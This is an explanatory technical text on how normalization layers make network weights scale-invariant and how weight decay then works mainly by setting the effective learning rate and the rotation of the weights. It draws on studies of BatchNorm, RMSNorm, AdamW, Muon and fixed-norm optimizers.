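If another BatchNorm layer follows, multiplying all of a layer's γ's and β's by the same positive number also leaves the network's output unchanged, without any change to other weights. This adds no further flat direction, because it is the same as rescaling every neuron in the layer and then multiplying the next layer's weights back to their original size.

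### Comparing networks by direction

Because the length of a scale-invariant weight vector w doesn't affect the network's output, w/‖w‖ is a natural representative of all positive multiples of w. For example, (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8). *AdamP* (2020) uses this representation to study optimizers. Badrinarayanan and colleagues kept every filter at norm one throughout training, which gave better test results on MNIST than BatchNorm with ordinary training.

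However, scaling each neuron's incoming weight vector to norm one is not quite enough for comparing two deep networks. Suppose a neuron in the second hidden layer has incoming weights (1, 1). If we multiply γ and β of the first neuron it draws on by 10 and divide the corresponding weight by 10, the weights become (0.1, 1) and the network's function stays the same. Yet the old and new weight vectors, scaled to norm one, have a cosine of only 0.77.

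Pittorino and colleagues fixed this by working through the layers in order. They divided each neuron's incoming weights by their norm, then rescaled γ, β and the outgoing weights so that γ² + β² = 1, and only then normalized the next layer.

### Flatter as well as sharper

BatchNorm makes simple measures of sharpness easier to manipulate. In the plain one-neuron network, rescaling can raise the sharpness without limit but can't lower it below 2. In the BatchNorm example with two incoming weights, the curvature with respect to w is 100 at the minimum (0.1, 0), 1 at (1, 0) and 0.01 at (10, 0). Rescaling w can give this curvature any positive value without changing the function.

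Dinh and colleagues make this point for weight normalization, which writes a neuron's incoming weights as

w = s·v/‖v‖

and trains the length s and the vector v separately. Scaling v makes the non-zero curvatures with respect to v as small or as large as one likes. It can also make Keskar and colleagues' random-subspace measure of sharpness arbitrarily low, although Dinh and colleagues had found no way to manipulate that measure in plain ReLU networks.

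This result covers only curvature with respect to v. The full Hessian also includes curvature with respect to the gains, shifts and output weights, which does not vanish as v grows. In the one-neuron network with BatchNorm, the largest eigenvalue at a minimum is ½(a² + γ²), which is at least 1 for every w, and the surviving rescaling can make it arbitrarily large. But in large networks most weights are scale-invariant, so making them all larger can flatten most directions.

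Training can cause such differences without anyone rescaling the weights by hand. In the loss plots of Li and colleagues, for example, weight decay reversed which of two solutions looked sharper. Multiplying the Hessian block for each neuron's incoming weights w by ‖w‖² removes the effect of their length. Adaptive sharpness removes the effects of both scaling symmetries.

### Very small weights

As Summers and Dinneen note, scale invariance is exact only if ε = 0. With the common setting ε = 10⁻⁵, the normalized sum for x = 3 in the batch 1, 2, 3 depends slightly on w:

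| w | Normalized sum at x = 3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.225 |
| 0.1 | 1.224 |
| 0.01 | 1.142 |
| 0.001 | 0.306 |

When the variance of the sums is well below ε, BatchNorm divides by about √ε regardless of the weights. If γ stays the same, the output then shrinks with the weights, and the gradient no longer grows like 1/‖w‖.

However, ε does not make the minima isolated if training uses the whole dataset as one batch, because a larger gain γ can compensate for the smaller normalized sums. At w = 0.001, multiplying γ by 4 restores the output on all three inputs. The ray of minima becomes a curve along which γ changes with w, and the Hessian remains singular. With several smaller batches, a single γ cannot compensate exactly because the batches have different variances.

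### Other normalization layers

Other methods differ in what they divide by, and therefore in which weights become scale-invariant.

| Method | Divides each sum by | What can be multiplied by c > 0 on its own |
|---|---|---|
| BatchNorm | the neuron's standard deviation over the batch | one neuron's incoming weights |
| Weight normalization | the norm of the neuron's incoming weights | one neuron's incoming weights |
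| LayerNorm | the standard deviation over the layer's neurons, for one example | the whole weight matrix |
| RMSNorm | the root mean square over the layer's neurons, for one example | the whole weight matrix |
| GroupNorm | the standard deviation over a group of channels, for one example | the group's filters |

Weight normalization fixes the effective length of a neuron's weights but doesn't standardize its weighted sums. If the neuron's inputs become ten times as large, so do the sums. BatchNorm would remove this factor of ten.

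Ba, Kiros and Hinton introduced LayerNorm in *Layer Normalization* (2016), partly because BatchNorm needs reasonably large batches and is awkward for sequences of varying length. LayerNorm computes its mean and standard deviation separately for each example, so it works the same way during and after training. In *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), Zhang and Sennrich simplified it to RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean. In their experiments, RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and reduced running time by 7% to 64%.

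Neither method makes single neurons scale-invariant. Suppose two neurons have the sums 1 and 7. Their root mean square is 5, so RMSNorm gives 0.2 and 1.4. Doubling the whole weight matrix gives the sums 2 and 14, and RMSNorm again returns 0.2 and 1.4. If we double only the first neuron's weights, the sums are 2 and 7, and both outputs change, to 0.39 and 1.36.

Ba and colleagues also describe a further symmetry of LayerNorm. Adding the same vector to every neuron's incoming weights shifts all the sums equally, and subtracting the mean removes the shift. Lanzillotta and Hofmann cite this as an example of a symmetry that produces straight flat regions. Its directions are null vectors of the Hessian everywhere, as with the output biases before a softmax. RMSNorm lacks this symmetry because it doesn't subtract the mean.

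When a ReLU follows any of these layers and each neuron has its own gain γ and shift β, multiplying a neuron's γ and β by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant also leaves the network's function unchanged.

### Normalization in language models

Most open-weight language models, including the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, use RMSNorm, usually at the start of each attention or feedforward block, before the weight matrices. Ba and colleagues note that normalizing only the input to a weight matrix does not make the matrix scale-invariant.

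Each block adds its output to a running sum, which the next block normalizes. Suppose the sum is (1, 0) and a block adds (0, 1). RMSNorm then gives (1, 1). If we double the block's output matrix, the sum becomes (1, 2) and RMSNorm gives (0.63, 1.26), so the next block receives a different input. To leave the function unchanged, we would have to multiply everything added to the sum by the same number, including the initial word embeddings. Even then, the function stays exactly the same only if ε is negligible and the model does not reuse its embeddings as output weights.

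*An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) analyzes the Muon optimizer by assuming that each weight matrix is scale-invariant, which it calls a strong idealization. It lists biases, skip connections and the unnormalized last layer among the things that break this assumption. Some models, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3, also apply RMSNorm to the queries and keys of each attention head, directly after the matrices that produce them, so each head's query and key weights are scale-invariant up to the effect of ε.

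A different rescaling leaves the outputs of all these models exactly unchanged. It multiplies any entry of the gain by a non-zero c and divides the weights applied to that entry's output by c. Here c can be negative because there is no activation function between the gain and these weights.

### Does BatchNorm make the loss smoother?

Ioffe and Szegedy argued that BatchNorm works because it stabilizes the distribution of each layer's inputs, which otherwise shifts as earlier layers change. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested this in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) by adding noise whose mean and variance changed at every step after the BatchNorm layers. The inputs to later layers became less stable than in a network without BatchNorm, but the noisy network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary BatchNorm.

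They proposed instead that BatchNorm makes the loss smoother. At various points while training a VGG network on CIFAR-10, they moved the weights along the gradient and measured how much the loss and the gradient changed. Both changed less with BatchNorm, and early in training the change in the gradient was smaller by a factor of close to 100. Several other ways of normalizing the activations had a similar effect.

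Smoothness in this sense is separate from the rescaling symmetry, because a loss can change gently along the training path and still have rays of minima and a singular Hessian. Santurkar and colleagues note that BatchNorm preserves all the minima of the plain network, since one can set γ = σ.

Their theory compares a network with and without BatchNorm at identical weights, so its result also depends on scale. For one neuron, let G be the gradient of the plain network's loss with respect to the neuron's sums on the batch. They prove that the corresponding squared gradient with BatchNorm is at most

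(γ²/σ²)(‖G‖² − (G·1)²/B − (G·ẑ)²/B),

where 1 is the vector of ones. The factor γ²/σ² can take any positive value, because σ grows in proportion to w. Shrinking the incoming weights makes the loss with BatchNorm steeper without changing the function.

The two subtracted terms come from BatchNorm's invariances. They remove the parts of the gradient that would shift all the neuron's sums equally or stretch them around their mean. The theory treats γ and β as constants, but in training these parameters do the shifting and stretching instead. In Ioffe and Szegedy's formulas, the gradients for β and γ have the same form as G·1 and G·ẑ.

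Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022), in *Batch Normalization Explained*, give a different account, based on where the network's function bends. Without BatchNorm, the output of a ReLU neuron with one input and no bias bends at x = 0. This is outside the range of the batch 1, 2, 3, so the neuron is linear on these data. With BatchNorm and β = 0, the output bends at the batch mean, x = 2, for any w. BatchNorm therefore moves the bends towards the data even when the weights are random, which gives training a better starting point. This account could be true whether or not BatchNorm also makes the loss smoother.

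An experiment by Zhang and Sennrich suggests that scale invariance alone does not explain the benefits of normalization. They trained a recurrent network to translate English into German and measured its quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations. The network scored 21.7 without normalization and 22.4 with RMSNorm, which divides a layer's sums by their root mean square. When they divided by the norm of the sums instead, it scored 20.7. The two divisors differ by a constant factor, the square root of the layer's width, so both methods make the weight matrix scale-invariant in the same way.

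## Weight decay in networks with normalization layers

When normalization makes weights scale-invariant, weight decay has no minimum to select, so it affects the trained network only by changing the course of training.

### A penalty without a minimum

For a neuron with BatchNorm and incoming weights w, the penalized loss is L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖². Halving w leaves L unchanged and divides the penalty by four, so the total keeps falling as w shrinks towards zero. It has no minimum, because at w = 0 the normalized sums are undefined (0 divided by 0). Van Laarhoven concludes that λ does not affect which function is best.

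The penalized loss does not even have a point with zero gradient. The gradient of L is perpendicular to w, so

(∇L + λw) · w = λ‖w‖²,

which is positive for every non-zero w. In the example with two incoming weights, the minima without a penalty were the points (r, 0) with r > 0. The penalty gives these points the gradient (λr, 0), so the ray of minima becomes a slope towards zero. In the plain one-neuron network, the same penalty turned the hyperbola of minima into a single minimum.

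If the penalty also covers the gain γ and the outgoing weight a, the constant ε in BatchNorm restores a minimum, but at very small weights. In the example with inputs 1 and 3, the minimum under a slight penalty is near w = ε^(1/4), or 0.056 for ε = 10⁻⁵. In larger networks, training usually stays far from such points because gradient steps increase the norm of the weights.

### Length as a learning rate

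Let u = w/‖w‖ be the direction of the weights. Since ∇L(w) = ∇L(u)/‖w‖, dividing a gradient descent step by ‖w‖ gives

u ← u − (η/‖w‖²) ∇L(u),

apart from a small correction that keeps u at length one. The factor η/‖w‖² is the effective learning rate. With η = 0.1, it is 0.1 if ‖w‖ = 1 and 0.001 if ‖w‖ = 10. The network's output depends only on the direction u, so shrinking the weights has the same effect as raising the learning rate. Van Laarhoven notes that this runs against the usual intuition that regularization makes a model more stable.

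Each gradient step is perpendicular to w, so it lengthens w. Let G be the norm of the gradient at u. By Pythagoras, a step adds η²G²/‖w‖² to ‖w‖². Without decay, and with G constant, ‖w‖⁴ grows by about 2η²G² per step. If G = 1, η = 0.1 and ‖w‖ starts at 1, then after 10,000 steps ‖w‖ reaches 3.8 and the effective learning rate falls from 0.1 to 0.007.

### The balance between growth and decay

With decay, one step changes the squared norm to

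‖w_new‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²G²/‖w‖².

Decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖² and the gradient adds η²G²/‖w‖². The two are equal when

‖w‖⁴ = ηG²/(2λ).

A gradient step of length ηG/‖w‖ turns the weights by an angle of about ηG/‖w‖². Substituting the balanced norm gives

√(2ηλ)

radians per step. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, this is 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees. The gradient norm G has cancelled. If G = 1, the weights settle at a length of 3.16, and if G = 10, they settle at 10, but they turn by 0.01 radians per step in both cases.

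Van Laarhoven derives the same dependence of the norm on η and λ, but mistakenly gives the resulting effective learning rate as √(η/λ). Substituting the paper's norm, (η/λ)^(1/4), into η/‖w‖² gives √(ηλ). Stronger decay therefore raises the effective learning rate, whereas the printed formula implies the opposite.

The balance takes time to form. If G is constant, the gap between ‖w‖⁴ and its balanced value shrinks by a factor of e every 1/(4ηλ) steps, or 5,000 steps with the settings above. If we then cut η to 0.01, the rotation drops at once from 0.01 to 0.001. It then rises towards a new balance of 0.0032 as the weights shrink, but this takes tens of thousands of steps, and many training runs end before that.

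### Tests on image classifiers

Van Laarhoven tested the theory on CIFAR-10 with a network of four convolutional layers and BatchNorm, trained for 100 epochs with many combinations of η and λ. Where the effective learning rate was high enough for the norm to settle, the norm of the first layer's weights resembled the prediction. With SGD, the best learning rate η was inversely proportional to λ, so ηλ stayed constant, as the corrected formula requires. The printed formula would require η to grow in proportion to λ. When van Laarhoven reset the weights to norm one after every step, only the largest values of λ had much effect on the test error.

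In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested more directly whether decay works through the effective learning rate. In a ResNet32 trained on CIFAR-100 with SGD, decay raised test accuracy from 73.6% to 77.7%. Nearly all of this gain came from applying decay to the convolutional layers, which had BatchNorm, and little from applying it to the last layer, the only one without BatchNorm. Without decay, the first layer's effective learning rate fell by a factor of ten in the first 50 epochs, whereas with decay it stayed roughly constant between scheduled reductions of η.

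Zhang and colleagues then trained a network without decay but, after each epoch, rescaled each layer's weights to match their norm at the same epoch of a run with decay. This rescaling does not change the network's predictions, only its effective learning rate. Rescaling closed almost the whole gap in test accuracy between training with and without decay, and adding decay to the last layer closed the rest. So most of the benefit of decay came from the learning-rate schedule it produced. They suggest that higher effective learning rates help because they increase gradient noise, but the experiment does not test that explanation.

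### Periodic instability

The balance assumes that G stays roughly constant. But a network that fits its training data well has small gradients, so decay can shrink the weights with almost nothing to offset it. In the two-weight example, the curvature at (r, 0) is 1/r², so gradient descent is stable there only if r² is above η/2. With η = 0.1, this means r must be above about 0.22. If λ = 0.0005, decay takes about 30,000 steps to shrink the weights from length 1 to that threshold. Below it, any small error in their direction grows at every step.

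Lobacheva, Kodryan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training with Batch Normalization and Weight Decay*, found that real networks can go through this repeatedly. They trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 1,000 epochs, with λ = 0.001 and a constant learning rate. To make all trainable weights scale-invariant, they froze the last layer and the BatchNorm gains and shifts. Each period had three phases:

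1. The loss is high, and large gradients lengthen the weights while training reduces the loss.
2. Once the network fits nearly all the data, the gradients become small and decay shrinks the weights, which raises the effective learning rate.
3. The steps become too large and the loss jumps. The resulting large gradients lengthen the weights again and stop the divergence.

For the small network on CIFAR-10, this cycle occurred at learning rates from 0.003 to 0.3. At 0.001 the weights did not shrink far enough within 1,000 epochs, and at 1 the loss never became low. When Lobacheva and colleagues held the weight norm fixed, the cycle disappeared, and the loss either converged or, if the effective learning rate was too high, stayed high.

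Early in training, the test error was lower after each instability, and it ended lower than in the runs with a fixed norm. The network also did not return to the same minimum after an instability. On CIFAR-10, minima from periods far enough apart differed in their predictions about as much as two independently trained networks do.

Lobacheva and colleagues also prove a weaker form of the balance that allows for these cycles. For small enough ηλ, if G stays between two bounds ℓ and L, then ‖w‖² eventually stays between ℓ√(η/(2λ)) and L√(η/(2λ)). Periodic behaviour also occurred with momentum, data augmentation and trainable last layers, though augmentation delays it because the network takes longer to fit the data. But most people lower the learning rate and stop training long before the cycles could start.

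### Rotation under other optimizers

AdamW divides the gradient by an estimate of its size, so its gradient steps all have about the same length. If we call this length ηU and ignore momentum, growth and decay balance when 2ηλ‖w‖² = η²U². The norm is then U√(η/(2λ)), which grows with the square root of η/λ instead of the fourth root, as in SGD. The rotation per step is √(2ηλ), the same as in SGD.

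Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, worked out the rotation for several optimizers with momentum, by treating the gradients as pure noise.

| Optimizer | Rotation per step at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| SGD with momentum α | √(2ηλ/(1 + α)) |
| AdamW with momentum β₁ | √(2ηλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)) |
| Lion | proportional to √(ηλ) |
| Adam with an L2 penalty | proportional to ∛(η²λ), and dependent on the gradient norm |

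Momentum reduces the rotation per step but makes successive steps point in similar directions, so the weights do not necessarily move more slowly over many steps. The last row corrects a second error in van Laarhoven's paper, which gives ∛(η²/λ) for Adam.

In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and a GPT-2 model with extra weight normalization, the measured rotation of the scale-invariant layers converged to the predicted values. The last layer of the ResNet-50, which is not scale-invariant, rotated somewhat more slowly.

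The dependence on gradient norms may explain why AdamW often works better than Adam with an L2 penalty. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the weights of different layers rotated at similar speeds under AdamW, but at speeds that differed by a factor of about 30 under Adam with the penalty. Validation accuracy was also about half a percentage point lower with the penalty than with AdamW. Forcing the weights of all layers to rotate at equal speeds roughly closed this accuracy gap.

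Kosson and colleagues also built versions of these optimizers without weight decay. These versions hold the norm of each neuron's weights fixed and rotate the weights, on average, by the angle that decay would have produced. The table compares the AdamW version with ordinary AdamW.

| Task | AdamW | AdamW without decay | Fixed norm, same settings | Fixed norm, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, accuracy | 92.2% | 91.1% | 92.4% | – |
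| Small vision transformer on ImageNet, accuracy | 72.1% | 69.3% | 71.3% | 72.5% |
| German–English translation, BLEU | 34.6 | 34.6 | 20.0 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 on OpenWebText, loss (lower is better) | 3.18 | 3.21 | 3.18 | – |

In the translation task, the decay was so weak that ordinary AdamW never reached its equilibrium. The fixed-norm version rotated the weights at the very slow equilibrium rate from the start, so it learned too little until Kosson and colleagues adjusted the setting. In the other tasks, controlling the rotation gave about the same results as decay. It also made warmup, a gradual increase of the learning rate at the start of training, much less important. Warmup helps ordinary AdamW, perhaps because the weights can otherwise rotate too fast before they reach equilibrium.

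The equilibrium rotation depends on η and λ only through their product ηλ. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, trained language models with AdamW at η = 0.002, λ = 0.2 and at η = 0.004, λ = 0.1. The loss curves nearly coincided, and the query and key weights were about twice as large in the second run, as the formula for the norm predicts. But settings with the same ηλ are not always interchangeable. Biases and gains usually have no decay, so their step size depends on η alone. Kosson and colleagues found that changing η at constant ηλ could noticeably affect the accuracy of a ResNet-20.

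### Drift towards lower spherical sharpness

Decay can also influence which minimum training reaches. In *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*, Lyu, Li and Arora (2022) define spherical sharpness as the largest Hessian eigenvalue at w/‖w‖, the weights scaled to length one. This equals ‖w‖² times the ordinary sharpness at w. In the two-weight example, spherical sharpness is 1 at every minimum.

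The analysis begins near a minimum, where the gradients are small. Weight decay shrinks the weights, which raises the effective learning rate until it reaches 2 divided by the spherical sharpness. This is the edge of stability, and from then on the direction of the weights jumps back and forth across the set of minima.

To see why this causes a drift, let s be the position along the set of minima and h the displacement across it. The loss is approximately ½κ(s)h², where κ is the curvature, and its derivative with respect to s is ½κ′(s)h². This is zero at a minimum, where h = 0, but generally not while h oscillates, so each gradient step also moves s a little towards lower curvature. The oscillations cannot grow indefinitely, because larger gradients increase the norm of the weights, which lowers the effective learning rate.

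Lyu and colleagues prove that, if ηλ is small enough, the direction of the weights approximately follows a smooth path along the minima on which spherical sharpness keeps falling. One training step corresponds to a time of ηλ on this path, so with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005 one unit of time takes 20,000 steps. The theorem requires that

- training uses full-batch gradient descent with weight decay,
- the loss does not change when all the weights are multiplied by the same positive number,
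- the loss has four continuous derivatives, which excludes ReLU,
- the minima on the unit sphere form a smooth set, and the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues apart from those for moving along this set or changing the length of the weights,
- the largest eigenvalue is unique,
- training starts close to the set, near the edge of stability, with a tiny random perturbation.

They tested the prediction on a VGG-11 network with a smooth activation, trained on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent. After about 680 steps, the network classified every training image correctly and had a test accuracy of 69.1%. Over roughly the next 47,000 steps, spherical sharpness kept falling and test accuracy rose to 72.0%. Training then became unstable, and test accuracy eventually reached 84.3%. Neither the fall in sharpness nor the later gain in accuracy appeared without BatchNorm or without weight decay. However,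 most of the gain came after training became unstable, a regime the theorem does not cover. A ResNet with ReLU also drifted towards lower spherical sharpness, so the smoothness assumption may not be essential in practice.

For linear regression with BatchNorm, Lyu and colleagues show that the drift leads to the linear model with the smallest weights among those that fit the data. An ordinary weight penalty would favour the same model, although with BatchNorm the penalty has no minimum.

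Spherical sharpness removes only the common scale of all the weights. With BatchNorm, each neuron's weight vector can change length separately without changing the function the network computes, but this can change the spherical sharpness. Suppose a loss is the sum of two copies of the two-weight example, one per neuron. If both weight vectors have the same length, the spherical sharpness at a minimum is 2. If one is about ten times as long as the other, it is about 100. A fall in spherical sharpness could therefore come partly from the weight vectors becoming more equal in length. In the VGG-11 experiment, the function must also have changed, because the test accuracy changed.

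### What decay still regularizes

Weight decay still acts as an ordinary penalty on parameters whose size affects the output. In a network with BatchNorm before every ReLU, these include the output weights and biases. They also include the gains and shifts of the last hidden layer, if decay applies to them, because no later normalization removes their scale.

The earlier BatchNorm example with inputs 1 and 3 has both kinds of weights. With a penalty on w, γ and a, and ignoring ε, the total is

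¼(aγ − 1)² + (λ/2)(w² + γ² + a²).

This loss has a minimum in γ and a at γ = a = √(1 − 2λ), where the two are balanced like the weights of a plain ReLU neuron, but it has no minimum in w.

Van Laarhoven points out that penalizing the gains of earlier hidden layers also has little effect, because the next BatchNorm layer cancels any common factor in a layer's gains and shifts. In preliminary experiments, penalizing the gains did not affect the results.

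The division is less clear in transformers, because most of their weight matrices are only approximately scale-invariant. For weights that are not scale-invariant, the gradient can have a component along w. Kosson and colleagues show that this component acts like extra decay if gradient steps shorten the weights on average, and like weaker decay if the steps lengthen them.

### From decay to fixed norms

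If decay works mainly by controlling length and rotation, an optimizer can control them directly. In 2017, van Laarhoven suggested fixing the length, partly because this leaves one less setting to tune. In 2026, several groups applied the idea to language models.

The method of Wen and colleagues, called Hyperball, fixes the norm of each weight matrix W at its initial value R. It takes the update U from another optimizer, scales it to length ηR, subtracts it from W and rescales the result to norm R:

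W ← R · (W − ηR·U/‖U‖) / ‖W − ηR·U/‖U‖‖.

The learning rate η is then approximately the rotation per step in radians. Wen and colleagues apply this to the attention and feedforward matrices, and train embeddings and normalization gains with ordinary Adam. Fixing the norm of a matrix does not limit what the network can compute if a trainable gain can set the scale instead.

They combined Hyperball with Muon, which equalizes the singular values of each matrix's update. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would have needed 1.2 to 1.3 times as many training tokens to match Muon with fixed norms, and about 1.1 times as many to match Muon with ordinary weight decay. The best learning rate also varied less with model size, by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2 to 4.

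The size of the advantage varied. On a public benchmark for training a small language model, fixed norms reduced the steps Adam needed from 5,625 to 4,875. Muon needed 3,325 steps with either fixed norms or tuned decay, and reached almost the same loss. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with fixed norms and Muon finished with a loss 0.04 lower than one trained with AdamW. These two runs differed in optimizer as well as in the treatment of norms, and Wen and colleagues chose the settings of both by hand.

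Other groups have developed variants. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* describes one that also fixes the norm of the output layer's weights, which ordinary weight decay would regularize.

In this 2026 paper, ordinary AdamW still trains the embeddings and the vector parameters, such as gains. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) fixes the norm of each matrix but adds trainable magnitudes inside the optimizer. *Curvature-Conditioned Multiscale Momentum with Sphere Constraints for LLM Pretraining* (2026) replaces weight decay with a fixed norm because its form of momentum would otherwise inflate the weights. *Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution* (2026) treats such optimizers as a family and argues that theory is a better guide to choosing a norm than to choosing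 λ.

Developers of the largest open models have mostly kept weight decay. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, Apte (2026) lists the published settings for GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which all use Muon with a weight decay of 0.1. Apte also writes that fixed weight norms have not been widely adopted.

As a compromise, Apte proposes multiplying λ by η/η_max, where η_max is the highest learning rate in the schedule. Under AdamW or Muon, the balanced norm is roughly proportional to √(η/λ), so with constant λ the weights shrink as the learning rate falls. With Apte's rule, η cancels and the norm stays roughly constant. The rotation √(2ηλ) becomes proportional to η, as it is with fixed norms.

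In Apte's largest experiment, a 932-million-parameter model trained with the new rule reached the final loss of ordinary Muon in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000. Both runs used λ = 0.1, so the new rule also applied less decay in total, and a weaker constant decay might have achieved part of the gain. Raschka, in *inkling architecture benchmark notes*, reports that Thinking Machines Lab used a similar rule for its large Inkling model, which it trained with Muon and a decay tied to the square of the learning rate.

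Weight decay may also have effects that keeping the weight norm fixed does not reproduce. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) cites evidence that weight decay lowers the rank of attention layers and makes models forget more of the benchmark questions that leaked into their training data.

Scale-invariant weights have a ray of minima. Weight decay turns this ray into a slope, while fixing the norm removes it. But Hyperball fixes only one norm per matrix. A layer of n neurons with BatchNorm has n separate rays, so n − 1 flat directions would remain. In a transformer, each entry of a normalization gain can still grow while the weights that multiply its output shrink, as long as the norm of the whole matrix stays the same.
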